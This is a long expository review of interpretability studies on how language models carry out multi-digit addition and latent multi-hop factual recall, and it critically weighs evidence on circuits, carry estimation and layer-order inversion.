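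Length may still matter within a family, because the circuit for (4, 4) could resemble the one for (5, 5), which could resemble the one for (6, 6), and so on, without those for (4, 4) and (8, 8) being much alike. In the first study, Sun and colleagues gave four-digit and eight-digit addition as an example of closely related tasks that the model computes in substantially different ways. They also found that the circuit for (1, 1) differed from all the others, and suggested that the model has memorized the answers to one-digit sums.

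### Accuracy and the order of the numbers

Sun tested the model on 1,000 problems from each class and required the exact answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and it was generally higher when the longer number came first. Swapping the two numbers sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, while chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points with samples of this size. Accuracy dropped steeply from (6, 6) to (6, 7) but declined more slowly when one of the numbers had a single digit.

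Sun connects these gaps to the families. Because a + b equals b + a, a model that had learned this rule could put the numbers in whichever order it handles better and do equally well on (8, 2) and (2, 8). Similarly, if a model broke an (8, 2) problem into an (8, 1) problem and a (1, 1) problem, its circuits for (8, 1) and (8, 2) should be alike. Gemma 2 2B has different circuits and uneven accuracy in both cases, so Sun concludes that it has not fully learned either property of addition.

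The swap gap is good evidence that the model treats the two orders differently, but it doesn't explain why. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, point out that people commonly write the longer number first. A model may therefore have seen fewer examples of the other order, and this difference in training would also produce uneven accuracy if the model used the same procedure for both.

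Within two of the families, equal length and single-digit second number, accuracy fell smoothly. Sun fitted the curve

accuracy = b − c · 0.95^(ax),

where *x* counts digits and *a*, *b* and *c* are free to take any value. The fit was very close, with an R² above 0.99. The base 0.95 stands for the model's accuracy on one-digit sums, the idea being that a longer sum is a series of one-digit sums whose errors accumulate. But the fit cannot support that idea, because with *a* free the same formula can produce any exponential curve. For example, setting *a* to about 2.05 turns 0.95^(ax) into 0.90^x. With three free values and about eight classes in each family, the close fit establishes little beyond a smooth decline.

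### Whether mixed lengths combine other circuits

In the first study, Sun and colleagues sorted the 64 classes into three groups. *Symmetric* problems have two numbers of equal length, *boundary* problems have at least one single-digit number, and *interior* problems are the rest, such as (6, 3). For each class, they took the most influential 10% of attention heads as the circuit. In symmetric problems, these heads were mostly in layers 14 to 17, with some around layers 5 and 8. In boundary problems, the heads formed one cluster in the early layers and another in the later ones.

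In interior problems, the influential heads were spread throughout the model and included many of the middle-layer heads that the other two groups shared. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model solves these problems by using parts of the symmetric and boundary circuits together. That would be a clear case of a model combining existing circuits to handle a harder type of problem.

The evidence that interior classes have diffuse circuits is weak. Every circuit contains 10% of the heads, so no class can have a bigger circuit than another, and "diffuse" can only describe where the heads are. The spread also appears in a map that pools all 42 interior classes, compared with 8 symmetric ones, and shows how often each head ranks in the top 5%. The 2025 study divides those 42 classes into three families. Three different circuits would look diffuse when pooled, even if each were compact.

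Overlap between the groups is not strong evidence either, because one head in the first layer and one in the last were active in every circuit. One could test the claim by ablating the heads that matter for symmetric problems and checking whether accuracy on interior sums drops, but Sun and colleagues did not report such an experiment. They also propose that the circuits for longer sums use the (1, 1) circuit as a subroutine, but they did not report an experiment that shows this either. They acknowledge that the algorithms themselves still need to be worked out.

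### Different circuits and different algorithms

Sun accepts that different soft circuits may carry out the same procedure, but considers it an advantage that the measure counts such duplicates as instability. Sun argues that a model containing the same mechanism twice takes longer to describe than one containing it once, and that learning theory links longer descriptions to weaker guarantees of good performance on new inputs.

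This is a reasonable argument for preferring models without duplicates, but it does not help us decide whether Gemma 2 2B has five algorithms or five copies of one. It also rests on the assumption that the copies exist. Two extracted circuits can differ only because the search picked different connections from a redundant set.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found a case of this kind. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a word from earlier in the prompt, varying how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words differed, but most worked well on both. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most conditions shared were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that Sun did not test whether the differing circuits in Sun's study also function differently.

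Their tests can also detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorized answer after another, and with the same methods they found circuits that differed in both structure and function. Adding a digit to one number changes a task more than replacing a common word with a rare one, so the copying result does not prove that Gemma uses a single algorithm for addition. But it does mean that a difference between circuits is not enough to show that Gemma uses more than one.

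Running the circuit for one class on problems from another would be more informative. Sun does not run this test, but does compare circuits made up of the 200 highest-scoring connections for each class. Within a family, these circuits shared many connections, and in some cases one contained another. But 200 connections are only about 0.25% of the model's total, and Sun does not report how many sums the model can still do using only those connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues used the same gradient method to select much larger shares, roughly 3% to 12% of all connections, in Pythia models with at least 160 million parameters. Those circuits kept only 2% to 15% of the models' accuracy on the copying task.

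Some of the differences between circuits may also be due to chance. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), this gradient method finds significantly different circuits when given new prompts from the same distribution. Sun extracted only one soft circuit per class, so we do not know how closely two soft circuits for (8, 2) would agree. If they correlated at only 0.7, splits between families at correlations above 0.7 would mean very little. But chance is a poor explanation for the five families themselves, because it would not sort the classes so neatly by shape. Something about the model's processing does depend on the shape of the sum, even if the algorithm does not.

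### What the experiment itself could contribute

Suppose the model always adds the digits in columns where both numbers have one and copies the digit where only one number does. In 41,736,205 + 38, the first six digits of the answer are copies and only the last two need adding. With two eight-digit numbers, all eight columns need adding. Because the score adds up effects over the whole answer, connections that copy digits would rank high for (8, 2) and low for (8, 8). The two classes could then fall into different families even though the model follows the same rule for both. This would also explain why (7, 7) and (8, 8) are alike. The explanation fits (8, 1) and (8, 2) less well, where seven and six digits are copies.

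Such an explanation is more plausible because Gemma 2 models produce one digit per token, so the model runs once for every digit of the answer. Baeumel and colleagues examined Gemma 2 9B just before it wrote the first digit of a three-digit answer. Most of the MLP neurons they studied were sensitive to the hundreds column, a smaller group was briefly sensitive to the tens column, and none were sensitive to the units. If the 2B version works the same way, a longer sum requires more runs through similar components, but not necessarily more components in each run.

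The solved examples could also matter, because they always have the same layout as the question and the model can learn from them how many tokens separate the two digits in a column. Components that use this information would seem important for a particular shape of problem without doing any arithmetic. Sun and colleagues found that using more than two examples made little difference to accuracy, but the circuit might change even if accuracy doesn't. Examples of mixed lengths would help separate the effect of the layout from the effect of the sum.

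Patching can also miss connections that carry only the lengths of the numbers or how to line them up. Both problems in each pair come from the same class, so exchanging values between them changes the digits but not the lengths. These connections therefore have nearly the same value in both prompts and score close to zero. If the model does choose between several procedures according to shape, the connections responsible for that choice could be missing from all 64 soft circuits.

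Falling accuracy also complicates the comparison. Sun's score compares the patched model's probabilities with the unpatched model's, whether or not the unpatched model is right, so for classes with many mistakes, the soft circuit includes the connections that produce them. Part of the difference between (6, 6) and (6, 7) may therefore reflect the difference between successful and failed addition. Extracting circuits only from problems the model solves correctly would show how large that part is.

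The two studies agree despite using different methods, which gives some reassurance. The first measured which heads could restore an answer, while the second estimated how much replacing each connection would disturb the output. Both separated equal-length problems from the others and found different circuits depending on which number was longer.

### Tests on other models

Later work covers other models, but none of the studies here repeats the comparison of 64 classes. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) instead varies the kind of question. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that take part in both plain addition and questions about hours, weekdays and months. On questions about what time it will be in a given number of hours, the model normally scored 86%. It scored 79% with every other MLP neuron in that layer switched off, but 48% with only those 28 switched off. The same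 few neurons contribute to plain sums and clock times, even though going from one to the other changes the prompt far more than adding a digit does. The test left all the other layers intact, so they may have worked differently for each kind of question.

Researchers have tested longer sums mainly by checking models' answers. Bie and colleagues gave commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 from 2025, pairs of equal-length numbers with up to 100 digits. Accuracy fell with length, though not steadily. GPT-5 did better when the length was a multiple of three, probably because its tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits, which leaves an incomplete group at the end of numbers of other lengths. So even when both numbers have the same length, accuracy can depend on how the digits are split into tokens as well as on how many digits there are.

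Two kinds of error accounted for 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes and 63% of GPT-5's. In one, the model added the numbers as if one were shifted sideways. In the other, it carried wrongly in a borderline column, where the digits add up to 9 or 10. The borderline errors looked largely independent. If each such column goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance of getting *n* of them right is (1 − p)^n, which falls as the numbers get longer even though the procedure stays the same. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) likewise attribute errors in Qwen3-4B's sums of three ten-digit numbers to noise in a single internal estimate of the carry.

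For equal-length sums, the simplest reading is that similar components do the same job and make more mistakes as the numbers grow. The case for a change of mechanism is stronger for unequal lengths, because the ranking of connections changes there. That case would be much stronger if a faithful circuit for (8, 8) failed on (8, 2) problems that the full model solves. If it solved them, the families would more likely reflect different mixtures of adding and copying.

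## Adding more than two numbers

A sum also gets harder when it contains more numbers, even if each number is short. People add from the right, so they know each carry before they need it. Language models write the answer from the left, so they have to write the first digit before the digits whose columns might change it. In 147 + 255, the hundreds digits add up to 3, but the answer is 402 because the units add up to 12 and carry 1 to the tens, which then add up to 10 and carry 1 to the hundreds.

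To put this generally, number the columns from the right, starting at 0. Let t(i) be the sum of the digits in column *i*, and c(i) the carry coming into that column. Nothing comes into the units, so c(0) = 0, and after that

c(i + 1) = ⌊(t(i) + c(i)) / 10⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Every carry depends on the one before it, so the first digit of the answer can depend on every column in the sum.

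### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that models use a shortcut. Before writing a digit, the model takes account of the next column to the right and ignores everything beyond it. The carry into that next column is then unknown, but it must lie between 0 and some maximum, c_max. So the carry out of it is one of two values:

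⌊t(i − 1) / 10⌋ or ⌊(t(i − 1) + c_max) / 10⌋.

If the two values are equal, the carry is settled. If they differ, the rule picks one of them at random.

With two numbers, c_max is 1. In 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13. The two possible carries into the hundreds, ⌊13/10⌋ and ⌊14/10⌋, are both 1, so the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 whatever the units are. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, and the two possible carries are ⌊9/10⌋ = 0 and ⌊10/10⌋ = 1, so the rule gives 3 half the time and 4 the other half.

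### Why more numbers leave more carries open

With *k* numbers, a carry can be any whole number from 0 to *k* − 1. The units column receives no carry. If a column receives a carry of at most *k* − 1, its total is at most 9*k* + (*k* − 1) = 10*k* − 1, so it also passes on at most *k* − 1. The limit therefore applies to every column.

The last digit of a column's own sum determines whether an unknown incoming carry could change the outgoing one. A sum ending in 3 needs another 7 to reach the next ten, but a sum ending in 9 needs only 1. When adding k numbers, the largest possible carry is k − 1, so the outgoing carry is in doubt if the sum ends in any digit from 11 − k to 9, which is k − 1 of the ten possible digits. This means only 9 is doubtful for two numbers, 7, 8 and 9 are for four numbers, and every digit except 0 is for ten numbers.

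One of the paper's examples is 186 + 261 + 198 + 256. The tens digits add up to 28, so they carry 2 if the units carry less than 2, and 3 otherwise. The units digits add up to 21 and carry 2, so the correct carry from the tens is 3 and the answer is 901. The rule gives that carry only half the time.

If the digits are random, all ten endings are equally likely, and the rule gets the digit right with probability 1 − (k − 1)/20. That gives 95% for two numbers and 85% for four. Baeumel and colleagues predict slightly higher accuracies, 97.4% and 87.8%, because they treat every possible column sum as equally likely. For two numbers, they give a sum of 9 a probability of 1 in 19, although 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9.

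### Predicted and observed accuracy

The first version of the study tested Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B on sums of 2 to 11 three-digit numbers, with 5,000 problems for each count. Each prompt was either the sum alone, such as "251 + 613 + 392 + 137 =", or the sum after one solved example. The models wrote no intermediate steps. The table shows how often two of the models got the first digit of the answer right without an example.

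| Numbers added | Rule's prediction | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 94.6% | 97.1% |
| 3 | 92.9% | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 79.2% | 83.4% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 72.3% | 80.4% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| 7 | 71.9% | 50.7% | 35.7% |
| 8 | 66.4% | 43.6% | 15.8% |
| 9 | 61.0% | 29.6% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 16.1% | 10.5% |
| 11 | 55.0% | 5.4% | 12.2% |

Whole answers were much worse. Mistral's accuracy fell from 93.4% for two numbers to 64.9% for three, 41.7% for four and 5.5% for six.

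The models match the rule reasonably well up to about six numbers, but not beyond that. With nine or more numbers, Gemma does about as well as picking a digit at random, so something besides carries must be going wrong. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the models saw few sums this long in training.

They also describe the rule as an upper bound on accuracy, but some models exceed it. With one solved example, Gemma 7B got the first digit right 96.5% of the time when adding three numbers and 90.7% when adding four. In the later version of the study, Gemma 2 9B reached 98.8% for two numbers without a solved example.

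This is possible because the predicted decline comes mostly from the coin toss, not from the short lookahead. Suppose the tens digits of four numbers have a sum ending in 7. The units add one to the carry into the hundreds only if they carry 3 into the tens, which requires them to add up to at least 30. Random digits do that about 2% of the time, so a model that never looked at the units could assume no extra carry and be right 98% of the time. If the tens sum ends in 9, assuming an extra carry is right 93% of the time. If it ends in 8, the likelier guess is right only 60% of the time. Always making the likelier guess gives about 95% accuracy for four numbers and more than 90% for ten, so seeing only one column ahead is not enough to explain why Mistral gets 79% for four numbers.

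### What reaches the first digit

A more detailed test used two numbers and varied where the carry came from, with 100 problems of each kind. These are the accuracies on the first digit.

| Carries in the sum | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 231 + 124 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| From units to tens only | 236 + 125 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| From tens to hundreds | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
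| Tens make 9, units carry | 246 + 155 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| Tens make 9, units don't carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

The models struggle where the rule predicts they should, which is the best behavioural evidence for it, but they do better there than it predicts. A model with no information about the units could not tell the last two kinds of problem apart. Any tendency to assume a carry would raise its accuracy on one and lower it equally on the other, so the two accuracies would average 50%. They average 74% for Mistral, about 72% for Gemma 2 2B and 87% for Gemma 2 9B. Some information about the units must therefore be reaching the first digit, though not reliably.

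In one of two experiments on the models' inner workings, Baeumel and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the models' internal vectors. Just before Mistral or Gemma wrote the hundreds digit of the answer, the probes identified that digit well and the tens digit less well. Their accuracy on the units digit stayed below 24% in every layer, compared with about 10% for guessing.

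They took this as a sign that the models ignore the units at that point. But a model needs only the carry from the units, not the units digit of the answer, and it could represent the carry without the digit. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) probed for carries in three-digit sums, and could read them from all three columns with almost perfect accuracy by layer 19. Probing Mistral and Gemma for carries would have been a fairer test of the rule.

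In the other experiment, Baeumel and colleagues intervened on Gemma 2 9B using the tens neurons identified in *Modular Arithmetic*. They ran the model on sums such as 347 + 231 = 578, but gave those neurons the values they have in sums such as 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens produce a carry. The probability of the original first digit (5 in this example) fell by 49.6 percentage points, and that of the next digit up (6) rose by 48.8. Neither answer starts with 6, so the swap must have transferred the carry and not the other sum's result. This is good causal evidence of a route from the tens to the hundreds, but it does not rule out a weaker route from the units, and the experiment involved only sums of two numbers.

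### A carry as a noisy estimate

Wen and colleagues, whose account of carry errors came up earlier, offer a better fit to these results. They propose that the model does not choose between whole carries but estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁ is the sum of the next column to the right, r₂ the sum of the one after that, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the correct carry. For the hundreds in 147 + 293, Φ is 1.3 + 0.10 = 1.40. In 147 + 255 it is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, which is barely above 1, so a small error in the estimate would lose the carry. If the error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is

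Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. With σ = 0.05, the carry is almost never wrong at 1.40 but is wrong about a third of the time at 1.02. The difficult sums are again those where the next column comes to 9 or thereabouts, but the units now make some difference, as they do in the accuracies above.

In Qwen3-4B's sums of three ten-digit numbers, errors did cluster where Φ was close to a whole number, and the formula fitted them with an R² of 0.80. When Wen and colleagues pushed the final-layer vector along the direction that separates a lower carry from a higher one, the digit changed. In the cases they show, a smaller push was enough when Φ was near a whole number.

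Their model was also better at adding a column than at estimating the carry. They used probes to read both quantities and recomputed each digit from the readings, with 86.7% accuracy. Substituting the true column sum for the probe's reading raised accuracy to 90.5%, while substituting the true carry instead raised it to 96.0%.

The fitted noise grew from 0.05 for three numbers to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, even an estimate of 1.40 would be wrong about 6% of the time. A short lookahead could explain the noise with three numbers, but not the growth. If a model used the next column exactly and substituted an average for everything beyond it, its estimate of Φ would typically be off by 0.05 with three numbers, the same as the fitted value, but by only about 0.06 with five. The rest of the noise must have another source. Wen and colleagues suggest that attention becomes diluted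 when it has to gather digits from more numbers.

### Tokens that hold several digits

Mistral, like Gemma, writes one digit per token. Llama 3 usually puts three digits in a token, so it has to work out all of 402 at once, and probes could read all three digits of the answer before Llama 3 8B wrote it. On the two kinds of problem where the tens digits add up to 9, it got every first digit right. It also got the whole answer right for 95.5% of sums of three numbers, compared with about 65% for Mistral and Gemma. It lost this advantage on longer sums, where its accuracy fell to 59.5% for four numbers and 11.0% for six.

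When tokens hold several digits, the difficulty with carries moves to the boundary between tokens. Baeumel and colleagues gave Llama models pairs of six-digit numbers, which take two tokens each. The last digit of the first answer token, the thousands digit, depends on columns that belong to the second token. Llama 3 70B got that digit right in 79% of sums with no carry, 67% of sums where the hundreds carried into the thousands, and 48% of sums where a carry started in the tens and went through the hundreds. The 8B model showed a similar sharp drop. These results are behavioural, so they don't identify the components responsible for the larger model's errors.

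### Many narrow rules and two parallel paths

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studies how a model adds the digits, which none of the work above explains. It tests Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J on problems with two numbers, each small enough to take one token. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers to the last position, and MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer there. About 200 neurons in each of those layers (1.5%) were enough for most of the model's performance.

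Most of these neurons follow simple rules, so Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls in a certain range. No single neuron identifies the answer to 226 − 68, but many of them each raise the score of 158 a little, and it ends up with the highest score. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems that fit the rule from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and had less effect on other problems.

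*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a related division of labour in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. It uses attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps leading to one answer. Researchers make these graphs by replacing the model's MLP layers with a substitute that is easier to interpret and tracing which parts influence which. When the model adds two numbers such as 36 and 59, one path roughly estimates the sum while another works out its last digit. The last-digit path includes a feature that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and favours answers ending in 5. If the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, 95 is the closest number ending in 5. The model can therefore correctly add numbers that require a carry without representing the carry as a separate step.

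Both findings are about adding two numbers, and it's not obvious how either mechanism would extend to more. Ignoring order, there are 55 possible pairs of last digits but 715 possible sets of four, so a model is less likely to have a feature for each. It could combine the numbers two at a time, but it would need to store a running total. The rough estimate would also have to stay within the same margin of 5 while adding up more numbers, each with its own error.

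### New heuristics or the old ones under strain

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether Llama 3 8B gets problems wrong because it lacks suitable heuristics. They compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but slightly lower total support for the correct answer. Too few heuristics therefore did not cause these errors. All the problems had two numbers, so the comparison does not show what the model does with a third or a fourth.

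Wen and colleagues varied how many numbers the model added and found the same pattern of errors near whole carries with three, four and five. This suggests that the model keeps using one mechanism, which becomes less precise with more numbers. But their evidence is error patterns, probes and interventions at the final layer, and they acknowledge that they did not locate the full circuit. As with longer lists, extra attention heads could be contributing without changing the error pattern.

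There is some evidence that harder carries involve different components. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* that a few attention heads in the middle layers control the carry, each handling carries of a different length. A carry that passes through three columns would then rely on a different head from one that passes through a single column. This conflicts with a strict one-column lookahead, and it would mean that the pathway changes with difficulty. However, the finding concerns the length of a carry chain, not how many numbers are added.

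Repeating the tens-neuron experiment on sums of three, four and five numbers could settle much of this. If the same neurons still moved the first digit by one but with less effect, the existing mechanism would be weakening. If they stopped mattering while the model still got the sums right, the model would have switched to another mechanism. For now, the results favour an existing mechanism that becomes less accurate as sums include more numbers.

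### Newer models

In June 2026, Wen and colleagues published tests of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models from 2025 with 4 to 8 billion parameters. When told to output only the number, Qwen3-4B got 86.3% of digits right in sums of three ten-digit numbers. Qwen3-8B had about the same noise on twelve-digit numbers as the 4B model had on ten-digit ones, so a larger model may estimate carries more precisely. Neither this study nor *The Lookahead Limitation* tested a leading commercial model, so their figures don't establish limits on the best models of late 2026.

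The difficulty isn't built into transformers either. A model that writes out its working can start from the right and write down each carry for later steps to read. Models can also learn to carry internally. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer trained to multiply four-digit numbers, with a space before each digit of the answer. The model learned to use each space to represent the carry into the next digit. The paper argues that large language models behave differently because their training data never forced them to learn a systematic carry.

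## Answering factual questions with two, three and four hops

The facts needed to answer a question can form a chain, like the carries in a long sum. Each fact to look up is a hop. The question "Which river runs through the capital of the country where the author of *Hamlet* was born?" has four hops, because a person would go from *Hamlet* to Shakespeare, then to England, London and the Thames. Asking only for the capital takes three hops, and asking only for the country takes two. Shakespeare, England and London are bridge entities, which link the hops but aren't named in the question.

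The studies below test *latent* reasoning, in which the model must answer at once and keep any intermediate result inside its layers. A model that writes out its working can instead put each bridge entity into the text and read it back. Without that option, models often fail multi-hop questions even when they can answer each single-fact question separately, a shortfall researchers call the compositionality gap.

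### The hop-by-hop account

The obvious explanation of how a model succeeds is that it takes one hop at a time, moving up through its layers. Early layers get from *Hamlet* to Shakespeare, later ones from Shakespeare to England, and so on. If e₀ is the subject of the question and r₀, r₁, … are the relations it mentions, such as "author" and "country of birth", then each hop computes

e(i + 1) = rᵢ(eᵢ),

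and it does so in later layers than the hop before. A bridge entity should therefore appear at an earlier layer than anything that depends on it.

In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe two studies from 2024 that did much to establish this account. In one of them, *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues found that early layers identify the bridge entity and later layers use it to complete the answer. Many failures occurred because the first hop finished too late, perhaps after the vector had passed the layers that store the second fact. The researchers tested this with *back-patching*, which copies a vector from a later layer into an earlier one and lets the model continue from there, so that the bridge entity gets another pass through the layers in between. According to Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit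 Reasoning in Transformers*, back-patching corrected a model's answers to up to 66% of the questions it had failed.

The other study, *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* by Wang, Yue and colleagues, trained small transformers on invented facts. Long after the models had memorized their training examples, they developed a circuit in which the lower layers found the bridge entity and the upper layers used it to retrieve the second fact. The circuit worked on new combinations of facts, but only if those facts had appeared in other two-hop examples.

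In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the account that models retrieve facts one after another on questions with up to four hops, because evidence from two-hop questions may not carry over to longer chains. They were also motivated by earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed the models' knowledge of the first fact. A model that needed each fact to find the next would have failed on those questions.

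### Reading entities out of a vector

The questions came from MQuAKE, a dataset that lists the intermediate facts for each question. Liu and colleagues gave them to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, and Llama 3 8B. The table covers the questions for which the model knew every fact.

| Model and number of hops | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 2 hops | 233 | 298 | 44% |
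| GPT-J, 3 hops | 133 | 366 | 27% |
| GPT-J, 4 hops | 42 | 178 | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B, 2 hops | 609 | 420 | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B, 3 hops | 330 | 477 | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B, 4 hops | 275 | 397 | 41% |

For the main analysis, the researchers used only the questions that the model answered correctly. They looked for each entity in the chain with Patchscopes, a method that makes the model put the content of one of its own vectors into words. They ran the model on the question and saved the vector at one token and one layer. They then wrote a second prompt with short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a placeholder, "x". They replaced the placeholder's vector with the saved one and let the model continue the text. If the model started describing Shakespeare, they counted Shakespeare as readable at that token and layer.

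Liu and colleagues did this at the last token of the subject, here *Hamlet*, and at the last token of the question, where the model has to produce the answer. They recorded the earliest layer at which each entity became readable.

### When the answer appears before the bridge

On the hop-by-hop account, the Thames should become readable only after Shakespeare. These are the average earliest layers for the two entities.

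| Model and number of hops | First bridge entity, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 2 hops | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B, 3 hops | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, 4 hops | 5.61 | 4.24 |
| GPT-J, 2 hops | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J, 3 hops | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J, 4 hops | 5.37 | 9.47 |

In Llama 3, which has 32 layers, the answer to a two-hop question becomes readable around layer 10, well after the bridge entity. The answer to a four-hop question becomes readable around layer 4, before even the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues call this *layer-order inversion*. The order at the last token is also the reverse of what the hop-by-hop account predicts. In four-hop questions, the answer becomes readable at that token first, followed by the third bridge entity at layer 6.08, the second at 13.18 and the first at 19.43.

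The averages for GPT-J show no such inversion at any number of hops, at least between the answer and the first bridge entity. For Llama 3, Liu and colleagues also counted individual questions in which both entities were readable. The answer came first in 37% of 258 two-hop questions, 46% of 185 three-hop questions and 70% of 116 four-hop questions.

### Broad recall followed by selection

Liu and colleagues propose that the model recalls many related facts in its early layers and selects among them later. This recall builds up across layers at a single token, as when MLP layers get from *Hamlet* to Shakespeare, and across tokens as the model processes more of the question. For example, "river", "capital" and *Hamlet* might together suggest the Thames without any layer having identified London. Attention in the deeper layers then extracts the answer at the last token. Liu and colleagues compare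 the early trace of the answer to an intuition that can influence the choice without taking part in the reasoning.

They express this as a sum over routes to the answer. With *k* hops, and leaving out minor routes,

P(answer) ≈ P(chain) · p₁ · p₂ · … · p_k + P(direct) · q,

where each *p* is the chance that one hop succeeds and *q* is the chance that direct recall gives the right answer. Suppose the model follows the chain 80% of the time and otherwise relies on direct recall, which is right 30% of the time. If each hop succeeds 90% of the time, direct recall accounts for 8% of correct answers with two hops and 10% with four. If each hop succeeds only 60% of the time, the shares are 17% and 37%. These numbers are invented, but they show that direct recall can matter more in weak models and on long chains even if the model uses it no more often.

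Liu and colleagues found some support for this pattern using activation patching. They replaced activations with values from a run in which random noise was added to the subject's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer, and measured how far each replacement lowered the probability of the correct answer. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer values at the last few tokens lowered the probability more than replacing them at the subject, and the drop grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the last tokens mattered much less than the subject. Patching the deep attention layers at the last token also caused a larger drop on longer chains, which fits the idea of late selection.

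The failures fit this account too. When a model knew every fact but answered wrongly, the later entities in the chain were readable less often in the early layers. In the deep layers, the correct answer was often hard to distinguish from the bridge entities.

### Whether the model uses the early answer

An entity can be readable without contributing to the output, so the inversion has to be judged together with the intervention. Llama 3's averages show the inversion, but its early values at the last tokens had little effect. In GPT-J those values had a strong effect, but the averages show no inversion. Even in GPT-J, the swap replaced everything in the vector that depended on the subject, so the damage could equally have come from losing *Hamlet*, Shakespeare or the Thames.

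The early readings are also noisy. Vectors from the first few layers carry little context, so Patchscopes sometimes produces random text that may happen to mention a well-known country or city. Recording the earliest layer where an answer appears makes the problem worse, because a single chance match counts. This probably happened in the unfiltered results for Llama 3, where the answers to three-hop questions became readable at the subject token at layer 2.63 on average, but the subject itself only at layer 5.34.

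Liu and colleagues tried to remove this noise by keeping only the 10% of generated texts most similar to the question. Choosing them separately for each question moved the suspiciously early result from layer 2.63 to layer 6.79, so much of that early signal was probably noise. The four-hop inversion in Llama 3 remained, with the answer at layer 5.10 and the first bridge entity at 5.88. Choosing the top 10% across the whole dataset left a gap of only 0.17 layers (5.76 against 5.93), which means little with so few questions.

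Filtering by similarity also can't remove guesses that fit the question. A text about London resembles a question about *Hamlet* whether or not the model has worked out that London is relevant. A useful control would count how often Patchscopes names the answer to a different question of the same form. If it named a wrong river nearly as often as the right one, the early reading would reflect only the type of answer the question's wording implies.

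Liu and colleagues write that they saw no inversion in two-hop questions. This is true of the averages, but the answer came first in 37% of individual cases. Either the hop-by-hop account fails in over a third of the questions that best support it, or the method often gets the order wrong. The rise to 70% with four hops is too large to dismiss, but it could partly reflect answers that are easier to get by chance.

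Some of the correct four-hop answers may be guesses. Llama 3 got 41% of both three-hop and four-hop questions right, although an additional hop should give it one more chance to fail. Much larger models did far worse on a stricter test. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built chains from real facts and removed those that a model could answer without combining the facts. For example, they rejected a chain if Wikidata, a public database of facts, directly linked two entities that were not neighbours in it. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models had learned every fact but got at most 12% of four-hop questions right. The questions and prompts differ from those in MQuAKE, but the gap suggests that many of Llama 3's correct answers come from associations between the subject, the wording and the answer.

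Liu and colleagues analysed only correct answers, so questions on which following the chain fails would drop out of their sample. Guessable questions would therefore be overrepresented, and more so as the chain got longer. That alone could make the inversion stronger with more hops, even if the model did not switch methods on harder questions.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data, since a model could answer those without combining facts. One of the remaining questions asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Even without this shortcut, the best models could combine the facts in 80% of cases when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% when it was a year,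 as in this example.

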